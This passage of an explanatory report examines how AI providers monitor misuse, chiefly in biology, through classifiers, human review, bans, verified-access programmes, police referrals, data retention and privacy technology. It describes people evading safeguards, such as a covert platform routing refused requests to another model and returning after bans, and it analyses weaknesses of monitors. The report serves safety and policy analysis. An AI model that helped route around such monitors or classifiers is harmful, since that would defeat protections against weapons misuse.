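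In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained it. In the company's tests, the new classifier sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model, by then Opus 5. The change mostly helped people asking about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork, and doctors and nurses. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but gives no recall figure, so outsiders can't tell whether it misses more of them than the old one did.

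OpenAI similarly acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. Both companies mainly respond by relaxing the blocks for people they have vetted.

### Human review and appeals

Sending a case to a reviewer takes longer, but doesn't interrupt a user who has already received an answer. A false alert at this stage mostly harms the user's privacy, because a stranger reads a harmless conversation.

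OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) gives the fullest description of the process. After an automated system flags an exchange, trained staff examine it along with the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour. They decide whether to dismiss the case, act on it, or pass it on for closer review. They work in secure systems with limited access to user information. The page is mainly about violence, but the policies it describes also prohibit weapons development.

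OpenAI's statement doesn't include the number of reviewers, how long they take, or how often they are wrong. These numbers determine how many alerts a provider can use. If each case took ten minutes, the roughly 5,000 alerts in the earlier example would take about 835 hours to read, while the 58 left after a second automated check would take less than ten hours.

Users can appeal a ban, and OpenAI says it reviews appeals "to confirm the outcome". It gives no deadline and doesn't say what share of appeals succeed. That share would be the best public evidence of mistaken bans, though incomplete, because some wrongly banned users won't appeal and some users who broke the rules will.

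### Closing accounts

When OpenAI's reviewers find an offence serious enough for a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately. It may also close the user's other accounts and look for attempts to open new ones. Someone banned by mistake can lose their stored work as well as the service, and if a company shares the account, the ban affects everyone there. A provider could limit the damage by suspending only the risky features while it investigates.

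Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, according to *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

A ban doesn't recover what the user has already obtained. In its September 2026 misuse report, Anthropic describes banning a group in Yemen that had used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. By then the group had built simulation tools that worked without Claude. Banned users can also come back, as happened in one of the report's biology cases.

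### Anthropic's five biology cases

The report describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. Anthropic withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries, and doesn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

| Research | What the classifiers did | What Anthropic did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grant application to alter the chikungunya virus, including how easily it spreads | Blocked all the related requests | Banned the accounts; told affected AI companies and government authorities |
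| Adaptation of bird flu to mammals | Kept the work to Anthropic's weakest models | Banned the user |
| Grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade immunity | Did not block it | Banned the user |
| Collection and computer design of venom molecules | Left the work largely unimpeded | Banned the account for evading regional restrictions |
| Computer redesign of toxins for a national research programme | Left the work largely unimpeded | Banned the accounts for breaking regional restrictions |

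The chikungunya case began with a blocked request in May 2026. Anthropic's classifier had stopped every related exchange, but Anthropic investigated further because the application presented the researchers as civilians while placing the work at a military research institute. Anthropic found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer its service. The platform's developers had also arranged for another company's model to answer requests that Claude would refuse.

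Anthropic finished the investigation and banned the accounts the same month, but the operator was back within days. Anthropic later found that Claude had helped edit write-ups of the chikungunya research, which now described the changes to the virus mainly as a loss of function. The classifier had worked on the original requests, but neither it nor the ban stopped the project from getting help.

In the bird flu case, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with two older models over several weeks. Anthropic thinks the models gave limited, mostly clerical help with study design and data analysis. This estimate supports restricting the strongest models most tightly, although it is the company's own. Opus 5, the less capable model that answers biology questions considered too risky for Fable 5, can evidently still do useful work. In the third case, it drafted an entire grant application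 in about an hour.

Anthropic couldn't determine whether the research was legitimate because the same experiments can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. Learning which viral genes disable the immune system helps scientists weaken a virus, but it could also help someone strengthen one. The venom project's stated goal was to find painkillers and other medicines, but its collection also included molecules that cause paralysis. In the toxin case, the researcher told Claude to describe the toxins vaguely in progress reports, which is suspicious but could have an innocent explanation, such as commercial or official secrecy.

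Even an honest researcher might not know the answer. Anthropic cites the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of scientists who mostly believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

In the last two cases, Anthropic could close the accounts under its regional rules without deciding what the research was for. The decision would have been harder if the same requests had come from a university in a country Anthropic serves, and the report doesn't describe what it would have done then. The classifier let most of this work through by design, because Anthropic built it to keep novices from recreating known weapons rather than to judge new research by experts.

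ABC News' headline *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) fits the chikungunya requests but not the last three cases. In NTI's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, David Stiefel, who directs its global biological policy, writes that people should neither dismiss the findings nor overreact to them. He was most encouraged that Anthropic had detected and disrupted the activity, which seems slightly generous given how quickly the platform's operator returned and how much work the classifiers allowed. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

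Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer its strongest biology capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. The cases partly support this, because the company learned more from knowing who the chikungunya researchers worked for than from their request. But the bird flu researcher worked in what Anthropic calls a credible institutional context. Verification can confirm that a laboratory exists and employs the applicant, but not how its research will eventually be used.

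### Verified access for biologists and security workers

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out the terms for organisations that want to use its main models for biology. Applicants must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and describe research that fits the institution's mission. Approved uses include developing vaccines, diagnostic tests and treatments. The terms also list protections against misuse by insiders, including a named person who oversees access, and require customers to report suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion, without a refund, and the terms mention no appeal.

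OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two levels of access to GPT-Rosalind, a family of models built for the life sciences. The Discovery tier covers everyday work such as reading literature and planning experiments, while the Research tier covers frontier work. OpenAI monitors Discovery users more strictly, presumably because their organisations have gone through less vetting. The page doesn't list which requests each tier allows or describe the monitoring. Applicants can question a decision by following the instructions in their notice or contacting customer support.

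The programme began with a research preview in April 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) says eligible organisations anywhere in the world have been able to apply since September. Laboratories at US universities have a separate route. A scientist without an institution would have trouble qualifying for any of these programmes, even if their research was harmless.

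Anthropic opened its biology programme later. In August 2026, it still limited biologists and chemists to its Opus-class models. Its Life Sciences Verification Program now gives professionals access to Claude Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that allow more biology work. Anthropic has also offered applicants for its rare-disease research grants exemptions from its biology classifiers for some projects.

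Security workers have a similar choice. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the company's general models block most cyber work, but qualifying security teams can apply for one of three access tiers with classifiers that block less. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* adds that vetted organisations can get that model, the company's most capable for cybersecurity and life sciences, through its verification programmes. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme also has graduated tiers, which give verified defenders more capable and more permissive models. This access can make a very large difference, as GPT-5.6-Cyber's much higher response rate showed.

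These programmes reduce false alarms for the people most affected by them, but they also make a verified account much more valuable to steal. A monitor on such an account can't treat expert questions as a warning sign. It can still check for work outside the approved project or a sudden change in who seems to be using the account.

### When to tell other companies or the police

In the chikungunya case, the platform sent the requests that Claude refused to Anthropic's competitors, which shows why a provider might warn other companies. Anthropic shared its findings at the end of its investigation, so the warning took days or weeks rather than seconds. A mistaken warning is hard to take back once several companies have acted on it.

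Reporting a user to the police can seriously harm them if they are innocent. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson, a law firm critical of OpenAI, cites the company's argument that too many referrals could distress young people if officers turned up unannounced. The law also limits what a provider may disclose.

The best-documented dispute over whether to report a user to the police concerns a mass shooting rather than a weapon of mass destruction. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT user in Canada whose chats described gun violence. Reviewers examined the account, and OpenAI banned it. TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (2026) reports that staff discussed whether to contact the police. Edelson says that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the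 police, but OpenAI did not. On 10 February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including five children at a school, according to the German broadcaster DW.

OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had not seen the "credible and imminent planning" its policy then required for a referral. OpenAI had since loosened the policy, so that a user no longer had to mention a target, a method and a time. It would have referred the account under the new criteria. OpenAI did not discover that the killer had used a second ChatGPT account until after the police named the killer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

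People who favour earlier reporting can argue that the police may know things the provider doesn't, such as whether the user owns guns. Others can argue for a higher bar because many people write about violence and very few commit it. Suppose OpenAI banned 1,000 accounts for similar chats and one of those users later killed someone. A reporting rule broad enough to include that user might also send police to the other 999. Neither O'Leary's letter nor OpenAI's later policy statement gives the real numbers, so outsiders can't judge whether the new criteria strike a better balance. It is also uncertain whether a referral eight months before the attack would have prevented it.

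Since April 2026, OpenAI has said that it notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", with mental health and behavioural experts advising on difficult cases. The imminence requirement suits threats of violence better than biological weapons, which take a long time to make. Someone could have a credible plan for months before an attack became imminent, and the authorities would have the best chance of stopping it during those months. Redwood Research's proposal for referrals to the FBI doesn't require an attack to be imminent.

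Anthropic writes that it would report users who obviously intend to cause harm. Otherwise, it shares intelligence with authorities "where appropriate", a phrase its September report doesn't define. In the chikungunya case, it informed governments without claiming that the scientists meant any harm. That is a much lower threshold for reporting than OpenAI's, though warning a government about a research programme is different from sending the police to somebody's home.

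## Privacy when traffic is monitored

Before a provider can report a suspicious user, it has to keep the conversation, and usually someone reads it. Most monitoring doesn't go that far. People who object to "scanning" may mean any of four things: a program scoring a conversation, the provider storing it, an employee reading it, or the provider giving it to someone else.

Suppose a nurse describes a patient's symptoms to a chatbot and asks whether they fit poisoning by a pesticide or by a nerve agent. A probe scores the exchange 0.3, which is below the threshold, and the system deletes the score and the text after answering. A program has scored the conversation, but nobody has stored it, read it or passed it on. Even if the score had been 0.9, the system could have stopped the answer and kept only the account number, the time and the score.

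Keeping only the score would protect the patient's privacy, but it could be worse for the nurse, because an employee couldn't tell the nurse from a poisoner. An employee who read the conversation would probably see that the nurse was treating someone and dismiss the alert.

### How long companies keep conversations

The table gives the data retention periods that Anthropic and OpenAI publish. The Claude figures come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, *How long do you store my organization’s data?* and *API and data retention*. The ChatGPT figures come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. The figures for OpenAI's API, which businesses use to connect their own software to its models, come from OpenAI's developer documentation.

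| Service | Ordinary conversations | Flagged conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude, consumer plans (July 2026) | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 years |
| Claude API, standard terms (June 2026) | Up to 30 days | Text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 years |
| Claude API, zero retention (November 2026) | Not stored after the response | Text up to 2 years |
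| ChatGPT, consumer plans | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Longer if security or the law requires it |
| OpenAI API, standard terms (November 2026) | Up to 30 days | Longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm |
| OpenAI API, zero retention (November 2026) | Not stored in abuse logs | Images that may show child sexual abuse |

In 2025, Anthropic introduced a much longer retention period, up to five years in de-identified form, for consumers who let it train on their chats. Its developer documentation from November 2026 describes the standard API terms differently from the June page, stating that Anthropic doesn't keep conversation content by default except with its most capable models.

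Anthropic can keep a classifier's score for up to five years after deleting the text, when nobody can check whether the classifier was right. If the nurse's account triggered another alert in year six, a reviewer might find a record of the earlier alert about nerve agents but nothing about the patient. The two-year and seven-year periods also apply to anything flagged as breaking Anthropic's usage policy, which covers far more than weapons.

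Google relies more on settings that the user controls. In May 2026, it told users of its Gemini apps that even with their "Keep Activity" setting off, it uses their chats to protect itself, its users and the public, "including with help from human reviewers" (Google, 2026). Under a March 2025 version of the notice, Google saved conversations for up to 72 hours with the setting off. It kept conversations that reviewers had seen for up to three years, separately from the user's account, even if the user deleted their account activity (Google, 2025).

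Employers often have more control over business accounts than the people using them. Google lets a company's administrators keep Gemini conversations for 3 months, 18 months, 3 years or indefinitely. Owners of ChatGPT Enterprise workspaces can also set how long conversations are kept, with a minimum of 90 days. Anthropic stores transcripts of some sessions on employees' own machines for six years by default, and makes them available through a service for companies' compliance teams. Workers may reasonably worry more about their manager reading their conversations than about a stranger at Anthropic doing so.

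### What zero-retention contracts exempt

Banks, hospitals and law firms often can't let another company keep their data. Anthropic and OpenAI offer approved business customers zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't store prompts or responses after answering. Monitors still run on this traffic. Anthropic keeps its safety classifiers' results but doesn't store most of the conversations they score.

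Anthropic may keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years even under a zero-retention contract, so a customer's privacy depends on how accurate the classifiers are. At the 0.05% flag rate of the final Constitutional Classifiers++ system, a hospital that sent a million requests would have about 500 flagged, probably almost all of them harmless. The actual number could be higher because Anthropic also has classifiers for other kinds of misuse.

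OpenAI's standing exception is narrower. The company scans uploaded images and files for child sexual abuse material, and keeps suspect images for a person to review. However, it reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models, after telling them in writing. Under one alternative, OpenAI keeps encrypted copies that its staff can review only if the law requires it. Under another, called Safety Retention, staff may read content that its classifiers flag. OpenAI can impose Safety Retention if it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity".

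Anthropic went further in June 2026 and ended zero retention for its strongest models by default. It requires traffic to these Covered Models to be stored for at least 30 days. As of November, they were the Fable and Mythos models from version 5 to 5.2. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that Anthropic needs stored traffic to find misuse spread over many requests.

Anthropic staff can't read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can get access when, for example, an automated system flags something. Each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers can't alter. This makes it harder for an employee to browse customers' data unnoticed, but the company still holds the data and might have to hand it over.

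### Leaving the data with the customer

OpenAI responded to customers' worries about such rules in August 2026. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across a customer's interactions without showing the interactions to OpenAI's staff. The data stays on infrastructure the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that only the customer holds. If the systems flag activity, OpenAI learns its type and severity but not what anyone wrote. The customer gets the full alert and can share the conversations in an appeal.

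Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's system with Anthropic's 30-day rule. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic announced a similar system, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Automated monitors examine a rolling window of traffic stored in the customer's own cloud account. Flags go to the customer's staff, who at a bank or law firm may be the only people legally allowed to read the files. Anthropic charges nothing extra, but customers pay their cloud company for storage and data transfer.

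*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the system entered public beta in November. Its alerts contain no prompts or responses, and neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud company's staff can read the conversations. In the meantime, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers can temporarily get zero data retention when they use the Fable models for internal work.

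These systems remove much of the conflict between privacy and looking for patterns over time, but they work best when the customer is honest. A bank will want to know if an employee or a thief is misusing its account, but if the people running a company are the attackers, they receive the alert about themselves. The covert platform in Anthropic's chikungunya case shows that some account holders organise the misuse. OpenAI's approach has an advantage in such cases because OpenAI gets a signal it can use to decide whether to restrict the account. But its staff would have to act on a category and a severity rating, which may not be enough to tell a weapons project from vaccine research. Neither announcement gives a detection rate or a false-positive rate.

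The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that OpenAI's system and its zero-retention contracts both exclude consumer ChatGPT plans. The strongest privacy protection therefore goes to people whose employers could negotiate for it.

### How Clio finds patterns without showing conversations

Anthropic took another approach in Clio, a system it introduced in December 2024 to learn how people use Claude. Analysts see descriptions of groups of conversations instead of the conversations themselves. It works in five steps:

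1. Claude reads each conversation in a sample and writes a short summary, following instructions to leave out names and other identifying details.
2. Another model turns each summary into an embedding, and a clustering program groups the summaries that are close together.
3. Claude writes a title and description for each group, again leaving out anything private.
4. The system drops groups that contain too few conversations or too few different accounts, and Claude checks the remaining descriptions for details that could identify someone.
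5. The system arranges the groups into broader categories, which analysts can browse.

The first step might summarize a nurse's question as "asks about symptoms of chemical exposure". If many other people asked similar questions, an analyst might see a group called "clinical questions about poisoning", but couldn't tell from the description that the nurse's question was in it.

Anthropic tested Clio's accuracy on about 20,000 synthetic conversations with known topics. Clio recovered the right topic 94% of the time, compared with about 5% for guessing. This is a good result for describing broad patterns of use, although synthetic conversations are usually tidier than real ones. To test privacy, Anthropic had Claude look for identifying details at each step, and it found almost none in the final descriptions. The weakness of this test is that Claude also wrote the summaries. If it doesn't recognise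 that an unusual job and a small town together identify someone, it may miss the problem both when summarising and when checking.

Grouping helps most when many accounts do the same slightly odd thing. Clio found a network of accounts using similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. The group stood out, although no single conversation broke the rules obviously enough to be noticed. Anthropic has also compared Clio's groups with what its safety classifiers flagged to find harmless topics that the classifiers often flag by mistake.

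For the same reason, grouping is bad at finding one person building a weapon. If a group needs at least 50 accounts, the 10 dangerous exchanges in the earlier example of 10 million can't form one, even if they all come from different people. They will either be discarded with the small groups or end up in a larger one, perhaps alongside exchanges from hundreds of toxicology students. Lowering the minimum would reveal rarer activity but make it easier to work out who was involved. For safety investigations, Anthropic can run Clio in a form that keeps the links to individual accounts and that only a small number of staff can access. Users' privacy then depends mainly on Anthropic's access rules rather than the size of the group.

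### Can stored activations reveal the text?

Storing a model's activations instead of users' words gives users very little protection, because the words can often be recovered. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) trained a model that recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly from their embeddings. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou and colleagues, 2025) proved that different inputs to standard language models almost always produce different activations, and introduced a method that recovers the exact input from the activations. The method needs the model's parameters, which a provider has.

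A provider should therefore protect stored activations as carefully as the text. A probe's final score is much safer because a single number can't contain a conversation. The 128-number memory of a monitor like the Iris Cyber Probe falls between the two. Someone who obtained it probably couldn't reconstruct a long session word for word, but they might well learn the subject.

Even under a zero-retention contract, some traces of a conversation can remain after the answer arrives, because prompt caching stores numbers that the model has computed from the user's text. The purpose is to save computing, not to monitor anyone. Anthropic holds these numbers in memory and deletes them promptly when the cache expires. OpenAI may store them in encrypted form for up to 24 hours on the machine that ran the model.

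### Confidential computing and encrypted data

Promises about who may read data usually depend on the company following its own rules. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an engineer who leads privacy infrastructure at OpenAI, argues that technology can give stronger guarantees, which outsiders can check.

One option is confidential computing, in which a processor keeps data encrypted in memory so that even the people who run the machine can't read it. Before sending anything, the customer's software requests a signed statement from the processor of which program it is running, a step called remote attestation. The customer could then release the key to its data only to a monitor that outputs nothing but an alert category. The overhead of running language models this way is small enough for a provider to accept. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and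 colleagues, 2024) measured it at below 7% for most typical queries and close to zero for large models and long texts.

The harder problems are practical. Attestation proves which program is running, but a customer still has to know what that program does. The provider will also want to update it whenever attackers find a weakness. Tetali lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the open problems. An appeal is difficult if the provider can't read the conversation that led to the ban.

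The other option is to compute on data that stays encrypted, or that is split among several computers so that none of them can read it alone. This requires less trust in hardware but takes far more computing time. *PUMA* (Dong et al., 2023) reported that its system, which divides data among three parties, took about five minutes to produce one token with a 7-billion-parameter model. At that speed, even a monitor that answered with a single word would take minutes per check, which is too slow for blocking in real time. Newer methods are faster, but a hosted chatbot's main model normally needs the readable text to answer the question, so hiding the text only from the monitor would not protect users. Encrypted computation makes more sense for searching stored records, or for two companies that want to check whether they have banned the same person without exchanging customer lists.

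### What privacy law allows

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal basis for processing personal data, even if only a program processes it. A provider will probably rely on its "legitimate interests", which it has to weigh against the user's rights. It must also collect no more data than it needs, keep the data no longer than necessary, and use it only for purposes compatible with the one it was collected for. The GDPR gives extra protection to health information, like the patient's symptoms in the nurse's question.

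The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. An automatic permanent ban could fall under this rule, particularly if the person needs the account for work. Having someone check the evidence first would help the provider comply, but the reviewer would have to read the conversation, so complying may mean less privacy for the user.

A separate EU law, the ePrivacy Directive, protects the confidentiality of communications and forbids others to intercept or store them without consent. Since December 2020 it has covered messaging apps as well as telephone companies. In 2021 the EU passed a temporary exception that let messaging services keep looking for child sexual abuse material, which shows that legislators thought the directive might otherwise forbid it. The directive probably applies less directly to a chatbot, because the user is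 writing to the provider's system rather than to another person, but it is less clear how it applies to an AI assistant that reads someone's private messages.

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what companies offering communications or data-processing services to the public may disclose. It barely restricts providers from examining what is on their own systems. If it covers chatbots, which courts haven't settled, a provider could disclose a conversation with the user's consent, to protect its own rights or property, or if it believes in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death or serious injury. The police generally need a warrant to demand the contents. Like OpenAI's policy on contacting the police, the emergency exception suits threats of violence better than slow work on a biological weapon.

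Court orders can override a company's deletion policy too. In 2025, in a copyright lawsuit brought by the *New York Times*, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI had been keeping deleted and temporary chats since mid-May, and that users were angry to find out. Sam Altman called for an "AI privilege", similar to the protection for what people tell a lawyer or doctor. OpenAI said it still normally deleted chats within 30 days unless it had legal or security reasons to keep them. A similar order could apply to logs kept for misuse detection.

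### Do safety laws require monitoring?

The main AI safety laws push companies towards monitoring but don't require them to scan every conversation. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and its accompanying code of practice lists monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs as one way to do so. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a company that promises monitoring in its framework may break the law by switching it off. US law on child sexual abuse material also doesn't require companies to search for it, though they must report what they find.

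The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that treat consumers unfairly or deceive them, for example by breaking their own privacy promises. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported on 15 October 2026 that the agency had confirmed subpoenas to both companies, in an investigation it began that summer. According to Axios, it wants documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Companies would have a reason to monitor more if the FTC found that safeguards were too weak, and to keep less data if it found that they had kept more than they promised. The FTC declined to comment further, so it isn't clear which of these concerns it more.

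### The case against scanning

People may avoid legitimate questions if they think someone is watching. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell sharply after the 2013 revelations about US government surveillance. People may fear monitoring by a company less, because a company can do little itself beyond closing an account. But it can also pass information to the police, and people tell chatbots about illnesses, legal trouble and family problems that they would never type into an encyclopedia. TechRadar's *Gemini warned me humans might review my chats* quotes an in-app message from Google telling users who save their activity "don't enter info that you wouldn't want reviewed or used". The message concerns reviews to improve Google's AI, not to detect misuse, but users have little reason to care about the difference when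 deciding what to type.

The purposes of monitoring also tend to expand. Once a company has software that can search every conversation for weapons, adding another subject takes little work, and governments may ask it to search for subjects unrelated to catastrophe. Anthropic's system for businesses already looks for stolen passwords and for AI agents that exceed their instructions, as well as for biological and cyber misuse. Those additions seem reasonable, and most customers would probably want them, which is partly why expansion is hard to resist. Retention periods don't always grow, however. Anthropic's *Data input controls and audit*, a policy from 2024 or earlier, allowed the company to keep users' feedback for ten years, and the current limit is five.

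False alarms also cost some people more privacy than others, because virologists and security researchers trigger them more often just by doing their jobs.

### The case for narrow scanning

Supporters of scanning can reply that a single successful biological attack could kill more people than almost any other crime. A provider must already process the text to answer it, so scoring it with a small program intrudes far less than opening a sealed letter. Very few people need to lose more privacy than that. In the earlier invented example, a monitor and a second automated check reduced 10 million exchanges to about 58. If employees read only those, they would see roughly one exchange in 170,000.

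Without scanning, providers would also have to rely more on other safeguards, some of which are intrusive too. They could require a passport from everyone who wants to discuss biology, or withhold the strongest models from the public. A student might prefer an anonymous account with an automatic monitor to an unmonitored one that requires identification.

This argument is convincing for automatic scoring aimed at a short list of catastrophic harms, provided that the company deletes harmless conversations promptly and someone checks alerts before punishing anyone. But the risk of a biological weapon doesn't justify keeping a user's conversation for two years and their score for seven over a minor breach of usage policy, as Anthropic can do. Giving catastrophic alerts a separate retention period and separate reviewers would fit the argument better. Companies could also publish how many conversations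 their staff read and how many of those turned out to be harmless, so that outsiders could judge whether the scanning was as narrow as promised.
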